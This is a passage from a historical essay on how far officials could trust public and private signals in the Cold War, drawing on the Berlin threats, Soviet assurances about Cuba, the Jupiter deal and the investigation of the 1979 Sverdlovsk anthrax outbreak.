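Katagiri and Min (2018) dispute this in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, arguing that officials have too much to read and that a message can influence them only if it stands out. Soviet media and officials produced more than 10,000 public items about Berlin, addressed at once to the Soviet population, East Germany, neutral states and the West. A private message had one intended reader and usually one purpose. By this argument, private threats should influence officials more than public ones, and hostile acts, which are rare and conspicuous, should influence them most.

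### What alarmed the White House

To test this, Katagiri and Min photographed thousands of declassified papers in American archives. The figures here come from their April 2018 draft. The version they published that November also draws on more than 18,000 documents and ranks the three kinds of signal in the same order.

Private statements came from 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American diplomats in Bonn, Moscow and Berlin. Public statements came from 10,715 items that the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a translation service inside the CIA, recorded from Soviet and East German sources. Another 3,726 White House documents showed what senior American officials thought. Katagiri and Min searched *The New York Times* for hostile acts and found 91. In 81 of them, communist forces stopped or detained military convoys and transports. The rest were seven weapons tests,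 a blockade, the shooting down of a plane and the building of the Berlin Wall.

Katagiri and Min then identified which documents were about *resolve*, meaning Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They cut the documents into 300-word passages and read a random sample from each collection, about 1,900 passages in all. In the Soviet statements they marked threats to close the routes or to fight, and in the White House papers they marked signs that officials saw such resolve. They used these examples to train a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees, each of which classifies a passage by its words, and combines their classifications into a probability. They used these probabilities to count the private threats, the public threats and the White House documents that expressed alarm in each of about 300 weeks.

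Their main model predicts the number of White House documents expressing alarm each week from that week's threats and hostile acts, allowing for alarm in the previous seven weeks. An average week had about 2.5 such documents. The table shows how much one additional threat or act raised that average. The range covers versions of the model with and without controls for elections, other Soviet-American disputes and the change of president.

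| One more in a given week | Immediate change in alarmed documents | Total change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Private threat from a senior official | +2.1% to +3.3% | +5.4% to +8.4% |
| Public threat from a senior official | +0.7% to +1.1% (could be chance) | +1.8% to +2.8% (could be chance) |
| Hostile act | +4.5% to +5.8% | +11.6% to +14.9% |

A private threat from a senior official had about half the effect of a hostile act, but the effect fell to about a seventh when Katagiri and Min counted private threats from Soviet officials of every rank. Public threats had no detectable effect in any version of the analysis. As predicted, public statements were also less consistent than private ones about whether the Soviet Union would fight. The program's scores for senior officials' statements had a variance of 0.029 in public and 0.019 in private.

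Min, in a shorter account of the research, says that these results completely rearrange the usual order, in which public statements come first and private ones last, but the evidence for the new order is weaker than that suggests. The data show that private threats from senior officials accompanied alarm in the White House, but the estimate for the same officials' public threats is so imprecise that their true effect could have been as large as the estimated effect of the private ones.

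The comparison with hostile acts also needs care. Since 81 of the 91 acts were interference with convoys and transports, "half as much as a hostile act" mostly means half as much as a stopped convoy. The study does not trace individual messages to their readers. It assumes that when private threats and White House alarm rise in the same week, the threats helped to cause the alarm, though a quarrel over access to the city might have caused both. Some of the difference in noise between private and public statements may come from how they were recorded. American diplomats summarised their private conversations and presumably left out the irrelevant parts, while the broadcast service translated everything Moscow broadcast.

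By contrast, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,203 American citizens considered public threats slightly more credible than private ones, apparently because of domestic audience costs. Unlike officials, the participants did not have to pick the threat out of a week's cables and broadcasts. Both findings could be right if audience costs make a public threat more believable to those who notice it, while busy officials overlook most public threats.

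Neither study examines whether the threats were sincere. According to a White House document that Katagiri and Min quote, Khrushchev said privately in August 1961 that once he signed a peace treaty with East Germany, any Western attempt to reach Berlin by force would mean war. He never signed the treaty, so nobody found out whether he meant it. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom they also cite, concluded that even the first public ultimatum was "ninety percent improvisation". A White House official who took Khrushchev's threats seriously would have written much the same memorandum whether the official had understood him correctly or fallen for a bluff.

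The results also provide little evidence about assurances, and by Trager's argument a government has less reason to be honest in its assurances than in its threats. The Berlin study suggests that the White House paid attention to what senior Soviet officials said in private, but not that it was wise to believe their promises. Events in Cuba tested the reliability of such promises in 1962.

### Moscow's assurances about Cuba

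Kennedy and Khrushchev both came to value private contact. In October 1961 Kennedy welcomed a secret correspondence, writing that their letters could be "free from the polemics" of the Cold War. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel 2023), a master's thesis on the missile crisis, finds that each man knew the other might bluff but still thought the other's private messages were closer to the truth than his public ones.

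In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba and keep them secret until they were ready. Soviet ships were delivering large amounts of military equipment by August, and in early September Kennedy warned that he would regard offensive weapons there as a very serious matter. In a letter of 25 October, Kennedy reminded Khrushchev that the US government had then received "most explicit" assurances on the subject (reproduced by HistoryCentral in *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Letters*, 1962).

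Some of the Soviet messages came through Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. In early September 1962, he told Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that the Soviet Union had placed no long-range missiles in Cuba and had no intention of doing so. Robert Kennedy repeated this assurance to Dobrynin on 23 October, the day after the president announced that the missiles were there. According to Robert Kennedy's record of that meeting, held by the JFK Library, Dobrynin interrupted to confirm that he had said this and added that he had specifically ruled out missiles able to reach the continental United States.

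Other assurances came through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet embassy official who met Robert Kennedy often and served as a back channel between Khrushchev and the Kennedys. In the summer and early autumn he passed on Khrushchev's promise to send no offensive weapons to Cuba. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave the president much the same message at the White House, saying that Soviet help was for Cuba's defence.

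Of the three, only Gromyko is known to have been aware of the missiles. In a later *Interview with Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin*, Dobrynin said that Moscow had told him nothing about the deployment and had ordered him to answer any question about missiles by saying that Cuba had only defensive weapons. He said that Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, had not been told either. Dobrynin had an obvious reason to say this afterwards, but his own cable on the meeting of 23 October, in the UMD Digital Archive, supports him. It shows him still arguing that the president had spoken only of missile sites that the Americans had "allegedly" seen. It also records that Robert Kennedy concluded that the ambassador himself had lacked reliable information. Bolshakov probably did not know about the missiles either.

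Khrushchev did not need envoys who could lie well, because he could deceive through men who believed what they were saying. Robert Kennedy could have judged correctly that Dobrynin was sincere and still have drawn the wrong conclusion about the missiles. Talking to Bolshakov as well did not help, because both men got their information from Moscow. Asking an envoy in this position how he knows would be more useful than judging whether he is sincere. Dobrynin could have cited only his instructions, and he might have been unable to say whether anyone would have told him if the truth were different.

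Dobrynin said in the interview that he was ordered to deny that there were "offensive" weapons in Cuba and to give no details. Yet Robert Kennedy's record and Dobrynin's reported reply to it both describe a promise about the missiles' range. If all these accounts are accurate, an ambassador who did not know about the deployment had turned Moscow's vague denial into a specific claim.

The formula was vague enough for Khrushchev to defend. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy that a cannon is defensive if it guards a border and offensive if an army masses troops around it to attack, and that the same was true of nuclear missiles. By that definition, he had sent Cuba nothing offensive. He could not defend Dobrynin's version this way, because the missiles could reach the continental United States whatever he meant to do with them. Gromyko later wrote in his own defence that Kennedy had never asked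 him directly whether there were missiles in Cuba, so he had not needed to answer.

Dobrynin's statement was also partly true when he made it in early September. The first medium-range missiles did not reach Cuba until the middle of the month, so even a perfect search of the island would have confirmed his account of what was there without revealing the plan to send them.

### The estimate and the photographs

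American intelligence did not correct the false impression. On 19 September the agencies issued a joint estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, which considered whether Moscow might install medium-range missiles there. The agencies acknowledged that the missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that installing them would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date and would carry far more risk than Moscow had accepted before. They recommended continuing to watch for such a deployment.

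The analysts had reasoned mainly from Soviet habits and interests, so their mistake did not depend on trusting Dobrynin. The estimate and the assurances therefore seemed to confirm each other. On 23 October Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the president had relied on both when he assured Americans that the weapons were defensive and that no blockade was necessary. But both could mislead if Khrushchev was about to do something without precedent, because his past behaviour would give no warning and his envoys would still deny it.

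One senior official, Director of Central Intelligence John McCone, correctly predicted on 5 October that the buildup would end with medium-range missiles in Cuba, calling this more a probability than a possibility. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, doubted that Moscow would attempt anything so brazen, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. McCone's suspicion came from the new anti-aircraft missiles on the island, not from a secret source in the Kremlin. He thought they were there to stop American planes from seeing something more valuable.

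Bundy and McCone disagreed about what Khrushchev was likely to do. Kennedy approved a flight by a U-2 spy plane, which photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Bundy showed him the evidence on the morning of 16 October. Before the flight, an official who considered the missiles unlikely could point to the assurances, the estimate and decades of Soviet caution. Afterwards, the photographs outweighed all of these because their likelihood ratio was far higher.

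The photographs also let Kennedy check Gromyko's honesty when the foreign minister visited two days later. Kennedy already knew about the missiles but did not reveal this because he had not yet decided how to respond, as Robert Kennedy (1969) notes in *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis. The president learned nothing new about the missiles from the exchange, but he did learn that Gromyko would stick to the official line in private, face to face with him.

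Gromyko also left with a false impression. He had talked at length with both Kennedy and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and took their silence about the missiles as a sign of calm. The next day he reported to Moscow that a military adventure against Cuba was "almost inconceivable" and that the general situation was "completely satisfactory", according to a commentary on the Soviet cables that Latin American Studies republishes from the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin*. Kennedy and his advisers were by then discussing air strikes and an invasion. The commentary raises the question of how Gromyko thought the Americans would react once they discovered the missiles.

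The deception harmed Moscow's private channels to Washington, but not equally. The Kennedys concluded that Khrushchev had used Bolshakov to mislead them and stopped using him. Dobrynin (1962) reported in a cable of 5 November that Robert Kennedy had promised Bolshakov a meeting with the president but never arranged it. Dobrynin had passed on the same falsehood, but Robert Kennedy negotiated with him at the height of the crisis, four days after confronting him about it. Sartori's theory of reputation predicts that a state caught bluffing will find it harder to communicate. That happened here, but the two governments were on the edge of nuclear war and still had to communicate.

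### The American promise about missiles in Turkey

On 27 October, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, where they were within range of the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy decided on two replies. In a formal letter, he offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left under verification. That evening, his brother Robert privately assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters would also be removed within four or five months, provided that Moscow kept this secret. The president did not want the American public or the NATO allies to think that he had given in to blackmail.

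Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles, but this does not prove that he trusted the promise. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) argues that the main point of the conversation was a warning that the president would authorise an attack on Cuba within 12 to 24 hours, and that Soviet officials understood it that way. Facing such a warning, Khrushchev might have accepted the offer even if he doubted that the Jupiters would ever leave.

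According to the same article, associates of Robert Kennedy apparently suggested a deal over the Jupiters to Bolshakov on 23 October, although the president had not authorised one. The article adds that this may have contributed to the dangerous escalation on 27 October. If the associates did suggest a deal, the American side had also sent a private message that misrepresented its own government's position, at least for four days. Back channels appeal to leaders because leaders can deny the messages sent through them, but this also means the recipient cannot be sure that a leader has approved a message.

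Khrushchev tried to get the promise on Turkey in writing by sending a letter that set out the understanding, but Robert Kennedy handed it back on 30 October. According to Dobrynin's cable on that meeting, in the UMD Digital Archive, Kennedy explained that such a document could irreparably harm his political career if it ever became public. He conceded that the missiles in Cuba had brought suspicion "even into confidential channels of contact", but pointed out that the president had also promised Khrushchev orally to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand, and had kept that promise. In a note to the cable, Dobrynin confirms that such a decision followed a private appeal delivered by Bolshakov that June.

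Robert Kennedy's fear of publication made the promise somewhat more credible. Yarhi-Milo, in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), asks how a leader can convince an enemy with private reassurances that are easy to give. This case suggests that the risk of exposure can help. If Washington had broken its word, Moscow could have revealed the deal and embarrassed the president before the voters and allies he had hidden it from. Robert Kennedy weakened that threat by returning the letter, because Moscow would have had only its own ambassador's account to publish.

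The United States kept the promise. Crews took down the last of the Jupiters in Turkey in late April 1963, about six months after the conversation. American officials continued to deny the bargain, saying that Kennedy had accepted Khrushchev's first, milder letter of 26 October and ignored the later demand about Turkey, which became known as the "Trollope Ploy". According to History News Network, officials invented this version to conceal the agreement, and recordings of the White House meetings disprove it. Framel finds that public and private signals in the crisis mostly agreed, but on Turkey they contradicted each other. The private assurance was accurate, while anyone who relied on official American declarations would have believed that no promise existed.

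Moscow could check for itself that the missiles had gone. The 15 Jupiters in Turkey stood upright in the open at fixed launch sites, and removing them required crews, transport and the cooperation of the Turkish government. Early in 1963 the allies announced that they were retiring the missiles and that submarines would take over their task. They did not mention Cuba, but Moscow could tell from the announcement that the withdrawal had begun. The promise also had a rough deadline, so if the missiles had still been standing in the summer of 1963, Khrushchev would have known that Kennedy had broken it.

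Dobrynin's assurance in September 1962 had been much harder to check. He had promised that something would not happen, so there was no deadline that would show whether the promise had been kept. The Americans could disprove it only by looking in the right place after the missiles had arrived. They had kept their spy planes away from the most heavily defended parts of Cuba for fear of losing one, so they did not find the sites until about a month after the first missiles arrived.

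Kennedy also gave up little by keeping his promise. The Jupiters were slow to launch and easy to destroy on the ground, and he had wanted to replace them before the crisis began. His conduct shows that a government will keep a private promise when the other side can check it and the sacrifice is small. It is weaker evidence that a government will keep a promise to give up something it still wants.

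Washington meanwhile had to make sure that the Soviet missiles had left Cuba. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships for American planes to photograph. The photographs let the Americans count what was leaving but could not prove that nothing had stayed behind. *Memorandum from Llewellyn E. Thompson to Rusk* describes a conversation after the crisis in which Thompson told Dobrynin of a newspaper report that the Soviets were hiding missiles in caves. Thompson said such reports made verification very important to both the American government and the public.

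## Soviet denials of a biological weapons programme, 1972–1992

Kennedy could check Dobrynin's assurance from the air because missiles are large and stand in the open, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. American officials and scientists therefore relied far more on what people told them when they tried to find out whether the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. For most of two decades, Soviet official declarations, private assurances and conversations between scientists all supported the false conclusion that it had none.

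The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes, sets no limit on quantities and provides for no routine inspections. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a huge research organisation set up in the mid-1970s. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes the cover story that Biopreparat did civilian work.

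### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow that had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but people can get it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. Infected meat would mean an embarrassing but legal failure of public health, while inhaled spores would mean that someone had released them into the air.

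In January 1980 *Posev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, printed an anonymous report that an explosion at a military site had released a cloud of bacteria and killed about a thousand people. When the American embassy asked for an explanation that March, the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied within days that people had eaten meat from sick animals, which private traders had sold illegally.

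American intelligence analysts did not believe the Soviet denial. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the analysts went back to satellite images from the spring of 1979 and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They also learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. By 1980 they had concluded that the facility had accidentally released anthrax.

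The analysts were right about the source, but some of their reasons were wrong. They believed the army had dealt with the outbreak almost alone and cited this as evidence, but soldiers took little part in the medical response. They also assumed that inhaled spores kill quickly, so they attributed the later deaths to a second wave of infection from contaminated meat. Anyone who found these errors could come to doubt the conclusion too.

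In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He doubted that the agency's second-hand sources understood the disease they were describing, and an American professor who had been living in the city at the time told him that nothing unusual had happened. The United States lost further credibility when it accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, because independent scientists, including Meselson, found that the evidence did not support the charge.

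### What the Soviet physicians said

After several refusals, Moscow invited Meselson to discuss the outbreak in August 1986. He spent three days with four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk in 1979. Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister, had run the response. Ivan Bezdenezhnykh, an epidemiologist, had investigated the source. Vladimir Nikiforov and his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated the patients.

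Meselson (1986), in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, recorded a very detailed story in which animal feed was short after a wet summer, so the authorities let private owners buy a supplement made from ground bone and slaughterhouse waste. In this account, a plant at Aramil, near Sverdlovsk, failed to sterilise one 29-ton batch properly because nobody read the pressure gauges, and workers moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. The batch went on sale on 25 March, animals began to fall ill on 29 March, and their owners sold the meat. Of the 96 people who caught anthrax, 64 died, all from the intestinal form.

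The physicians gave Meselson original warning leaflets, an autopsy photograph and a copy of Burgasov's official report. Much of what they told him was true, including the date of the first cases, the approximate death toll and the deaths of sheep south of the city. They also seemed to be making a shameful admission, that a bone-meal plant had been badly run. This was weak evidence of honesty, because it was less damaging than admitting to a treaty breach.

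Meselson briefed American officials the next month. According to a State Department cable that Wampler and Blanton summarise, he thought the story "seemed to hang together" but wanted specialists to pursue it. The department commented that he had not asked the Soviets the "tough questions".

In October 1986 Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, led a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences to Moscow. Nikiforov gave the group a two-hour lecture with autopsy slides, then came back with Yampolskaya to answer questions. In his private notes, Lederberg (1986) wrote that he had "very little doubt" that the two doctors were describing their own experience of an intestinal anthrax epidemic. He thought it would be extremely imprudent for the United States to keep citing the epidemic as proof of a violation. But he noted that nothing the doctors had said addressed the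 military facility's purpose.

In August the physicians told Meselson that no two cases occurred in the same household, but in October Nikiforov recalled that perhaps ten families had more than one case, and one family had three. In its minutes, the National Academy of Sciences (1986) listed this as new information and did not remark on the contradiction. The discrepancy may have been an honest mistake, but it bore directly on the explanation, because if meat was the cause, people who ate together should often have fallen ill together.

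In April 1988, Burgasov, Nikiforov and a colleague repeated their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They said that almost no children had fallen sick because families saved their meat for the adult who did the heaviest work and schools served only inspected meat. When someone asked what the military facility did, Burgasov referred the question to the Defence Ministry.

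That September, Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He wrote that the American version needed an objective review, and that further Soviet openness could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". The Soviet account had not persuaded sceptics in the US government. In December 1987 President Reagan had told Congress that it did not fit the information available to his government. In May 1988 the CIA issued a secret critique subtitled *The Deception Continues*, in which it disputed, among other things, the claim that men were more vulnerable because drinking had given them ulcers or gastritis.

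Each side relied partly on evidence the other could not examine. Most of the CIA's material was classified, so Meselson could not evaluate it in public. Unlike Meselson, most of the officials who dismissed the physicians had not heard them at length.

### Good faith and cover stories

The American and Soviet academies of sciences held three more meetings on biological weapons before the end of 1989. The Americans called the meetings unofficial, but the Soviet delegations included men from the foreign and defence ministries, which made them Track 1.5 talks. At the first of these friendly meetings, in 1986, the American political scientist John Steinbruner said that the problem of controlling biological weapons lay almost entirely in the future. A Soviet political scientist said he did not think anyone was violating the convention, although Biopreparat, part of the secret Soviet weapons programme,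 had by then existed for about ten years.

At least some of the Soviet scientists had nothing to reveal. Several told the Americans that they had learned about Sverdlovsk only from a briefing before the 1986 meeting. The Soviet scientists were frank about a subject they did know. When the Americans complained in Washington in May 1988 that the Soviet press was blaming the Pentagon for creating AIDS, the Soviet visitors immediately said that scientists knew this was untrue, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1988).

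The groups also worked on how inspectors might one day visit laboratories, and in London in April 1989 they sorted dangerous microbes into categories that might each have a permitted quantity. In Moscow that October, a Soviet officer, Colonel Rayevskiy, objected that the proposed limit would allow 500 tons of anthrax, which he thought far too much. His objection was reasonable whether or not he knew how much anthrax the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could produce, which later estimates put at 300 tons in 220 days.

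The next day the Americans became the first foreigners to tour the army's Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. Its director said that it did no classified work. In its report on the visit, the National Academy of Sciences (1989) described the laboratories as comparatively primitive and noted that approval had gone up to the chief of the general staff. A government with no weapons programme would have been willing to show visitors such a place, but so would one that kept its programme elsewhere. The biologists came away mostly with impressions rather than the kind of measurements that scientists discussing nuclear testing obtained in the same years.

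It is harder to say which of the physicians knew the truth. Yampolskaya probably spoke in good faith. She told Lederberg that she had only cared for patients and had first heard the details of how the outbreak supposedly spread when Bezdenezhnykh explained them to Meselson in front of her. She later co-authored the study that disproved this explanation.

Nikiforov may have been sincere but mistaken. He told Lederberg that he had seen inhalation anthrax in Albania, that its distinctive sign was damage to the lung tissue, and that the Sverdlovsk autopsies showed none. But inhaled anthrax typically damages the area between the lungs, and Meselson's notes on Nikiforov's own photographs mention blackened lymph nodes "around the lungs and intestines". Meselson saw this clue in August 1986, but he was not a pathologist and Nikiforov did not point it out.

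Bezdenezhnykh, who supplied the claim about the bone meal, died within weeks of meeting Meselson. Burgasov had signed the official report and is the most likely of the four to have known more, but his position does not prove that he did. He later gave Meselson's team documents on the livestock deaths. He avoided having to lie about the facility by sending the question to the Defence Ministry.

### Pasechnik, the Kremlin and Yeltsin

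In late October 1989, three weeks after the Leningrad tour, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain. He described a vast effort that included genetically engineered pathogens, and unlike the physicians, he was talking about work he had supervised.

According to internal papers that Hoffman later obtained, the Foreign Ministry suggested in January 1990 exchanging some information with the West and saying that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all Moscow's earlier statements that it had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording. Two Communist Party officials complained that the deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" such information, though the draft had gone to only fifteen people.

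In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested formally. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter on the programme's history that left out a good deal. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners, and that Gorbachev's role before the letter is unclear. A foreign leader who asked Gorbachev for the facts might therefore have received a sincere but wrong answer, as in Davis's model of a misinformed leader.

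Shevardnadze had no such excuse by the summer, because Zaikov's letter had gone to him as well as to Gorbachev. Two days after the letter, James Baker, the American secretary of state, handed him a paper on the programme during a drive together. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze said that "he didn't think it could be so" but would check. On 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons," speaking from notes that officials had prepared in Zaikov's office.

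Shultz was right to believe what Shevardnadze told him privately about Afghanistan in 1987, but Baker would have been wrong to believe Shevardnadze's denial of a biological weapons programme in 1990. Gorbachev wanted Soviet troops out of Afghanistan and everyone could see whether they left, whereas the weapons programme was secret and the military wanted to keep it. An official's honesty on one subject is therefore a poor guide to his honesty on another where his government has different interests. British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived.

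Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct. In May, a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. When the interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, the first reason he gave was that nobody had asked him about it.

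Even after Yeltsin's admission, the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament doubted that the infection had come from the facility. As late as 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, told an interviewer that his computer analysis favoured sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute. Like the physicians, Yeltsin had offered a conclusion without giving the evidence for it.

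### Where the victims were on 2 April

Meselson reached Sverdlovsk, by then renamed Yekaterinburg, in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. His team included Yampolskaya and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. Doctors told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) explain in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* how they reconstructed the outbreak without those records.

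They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. They compared it with grave markers in the cemetery, where 61 names matched, and with hospital lists and pathologists' notes. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their relatives. The interviewers mainly wanted to know where each patient had lived, worked and spent time before falling ill. In The Scientist's *Matthew Meselson*, Meselson recalls worrying that families would throw out the women doing the interviews, but "everybody gave them tea and cake".

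The team had home and workplace addresses for 66 patients and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. It placed day workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, and placing them at home instead raised the count to 60. Moving them favoured the hypothesis, but the pattern was obvious without it.

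Nine patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the affected part of the city. Relatives and friends said that five of them had attended army reserve classes that week at Compound 32, a base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening, so they must have been exposed to the spores during the day that week. All five died. In 1986 the physicians had told Meselson that there were no cases among military personnel.

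The team then obtained weather records from an archive in Colorado. On 2 April the wind blew along the line of the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It blew that way at no other time between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness on 4 April, and in fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of the month.

Infected livestock had also died in six villages along the extension of the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. One was Kashino, which a 1980 émigré account in *The New York Times* had placed in the path of the cloud. Nikiforov had told Lederberg that he had never heard of it.

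| Evidence | What infected meat would lead one to expect | What an airborne release would lead one to expect | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime locations of patients | Scattered among buyers of the meat | A narrow strip downwind | 60 of 66 in one strip |
| Patients from other districts | No particular place in common | A visit to the strip | Five of nine had been at a base inside it |
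| Order of illness | Animals clearly before people | Both at about the same time | First human case on 4 April, first confirmed animal deaths on 5 April |
| Autopsies | Infection that began in the gut | Characteristic damage between the lungs | Damage between the lungs |

The order of illness is less certain than the rest because some documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, neither with a confirmed diagnosis of anthrax.

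The evidence in the last row came from Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two local pathologists who had performed autopsies during the epidemic. They had kept notes on 42 of the cases, along with preserved tissue that other specialists could examine for themselves. Decades later, Medical Xpress (2016) reported that scientists had read the bacterium's genome from the tissue.

One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have killed far more people next to it than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a cloud spreads in the wind. In this model, the dose along the middle of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind. But the cloud also widens and reaches more people, so the dose summed across its width falls only by a factor of 4.

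The last victim fell ill more than five weeks after 2 April, but experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. Exposure on that one day could therefore also explain the late deaths, so the American analysts had not needed to assume a second wave of infected meat.

The study could not establish how much anthrax had escaped. Anthrax killed about 2% of the workers in the ceramics factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres downwind. If people vary in susceptibility as widely as monkeys do, inhaling an average of nine spores would cause that death rate, and the release could have weighed a few milligrams. If everyone is equally susceptible, the release was about 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. American intelligence had estimated as much as 10 kilograms, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted"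 at Meselson's figures. The quantity mattered because a gram might have come from defensive research, which the convention permits.

### Asking for explanations and asking for facts

In 1986 Meselson and Lederberg asked experts what had caused the outbreak. All four physicians repeated the conclusion of the same official investigation, so their agreement added little evidence. Yampolskaya, like Dobrynin in 1962, could have sincerely passed on a cover story that she believed was true.

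Guillemin's interviewers could learn what they needed even from people who believed the cover story. A widow who thought bad meat had killed her husband could still say which factory he worked in and when he became ill. To mislead the team, families would have had to know which way the wind blew on 2 April 1979 and coordinate their answers to match. Their memories were thirteen years old, and some were surely wrong, but random mistakes would have scattered the points on the map and made the strip of cases harder to see.

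The difference lay more in the questions than in the people. Meselson asked the physicians for checkable facts and got some useful ones, including that almost a third of the patients worked at one ceramics factory. With a list of patients' home and work addresses, he could have drawn a rough version of the map in 1986, since the weather records were in an American archive. Moscow might have withheld or falsified the list, but to forge it convincingly, officials would have had to foresee how he would use it. Lederberg suggested interviewing survivors and victims' families that year, mainly to learn more about symptoms, but foreign investigators could not get into the city.

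The families did not know what Compound 19 was making. That information came from people inside the programme, above all Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States and described the site as an industrial producer of anthrax. Former participants also explained the accident, saying that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter on a vent. But Alibek had only heard about the accident from colleagues, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. He dated it to Friday 30 March, but the five reservists did not start their classes until the following Monday, a date that an interviewee of Guillemin's team could confirm from a diary.

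## Scientists' talks on nuclear testing and missile defence, 1957–1989

By 1986, when Meselson went to Moscow to ask about anthrax, American and Soviet scientists had been meeting unofficially about nuclear weapons for almost thirty years. The nuclear talks proved a better guide to Soviet intentions than the biological ones, though the physicists were not necessarily more honest. Some Soviet scientists came to favour limits on missile defence years before their government did. On nuclear testing, Soviet scientists got permission for Americans to bring instruments into the country and take some measurements themselves.

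### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the name

The first Pugwash conference met in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling for an end to the arms race. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other way to discuss security policy with each other, as Rani notes in a 2022 case study of Pugwash and missile defence. In 1960 the magazine editor Norman Cousins founded the Dartmouth conferences, which gave prominent Americans and Soviets from other fields a similar opportunity.

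The name "Track II" came two decades later. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, writes in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy* that the term first appeared in print in 1981–82, in a magazine article he co-wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson. Governments distance themselves from such talks. In Stanford University Press' *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, a former senior American official recalls having foreign governments told "in no uncertain terms" that Washington was not involved in one initiative or another.

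Unofficial talks can still inform each side about the other's plans, but only as well as the participants know them. They can persuade participants, who may then lobby their own governments, but this matters only if someone in power listens. They can also arrange checks, such as a visit or a measurement, whose results do not depend on the participants' honesty. Rani found no evidence that either government used Pugwash to share information about its missile defence plans, so any influence the scientists had came through persuasion.

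### From Kosygin's refusal to the 1972 treaty

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. By the early 1960s some American scientists had concluded that ABMs would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. The cheapest response to a rival's defences is to build more warheads, which speeds up the arms race. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then face only the enemy's surviving missiles.

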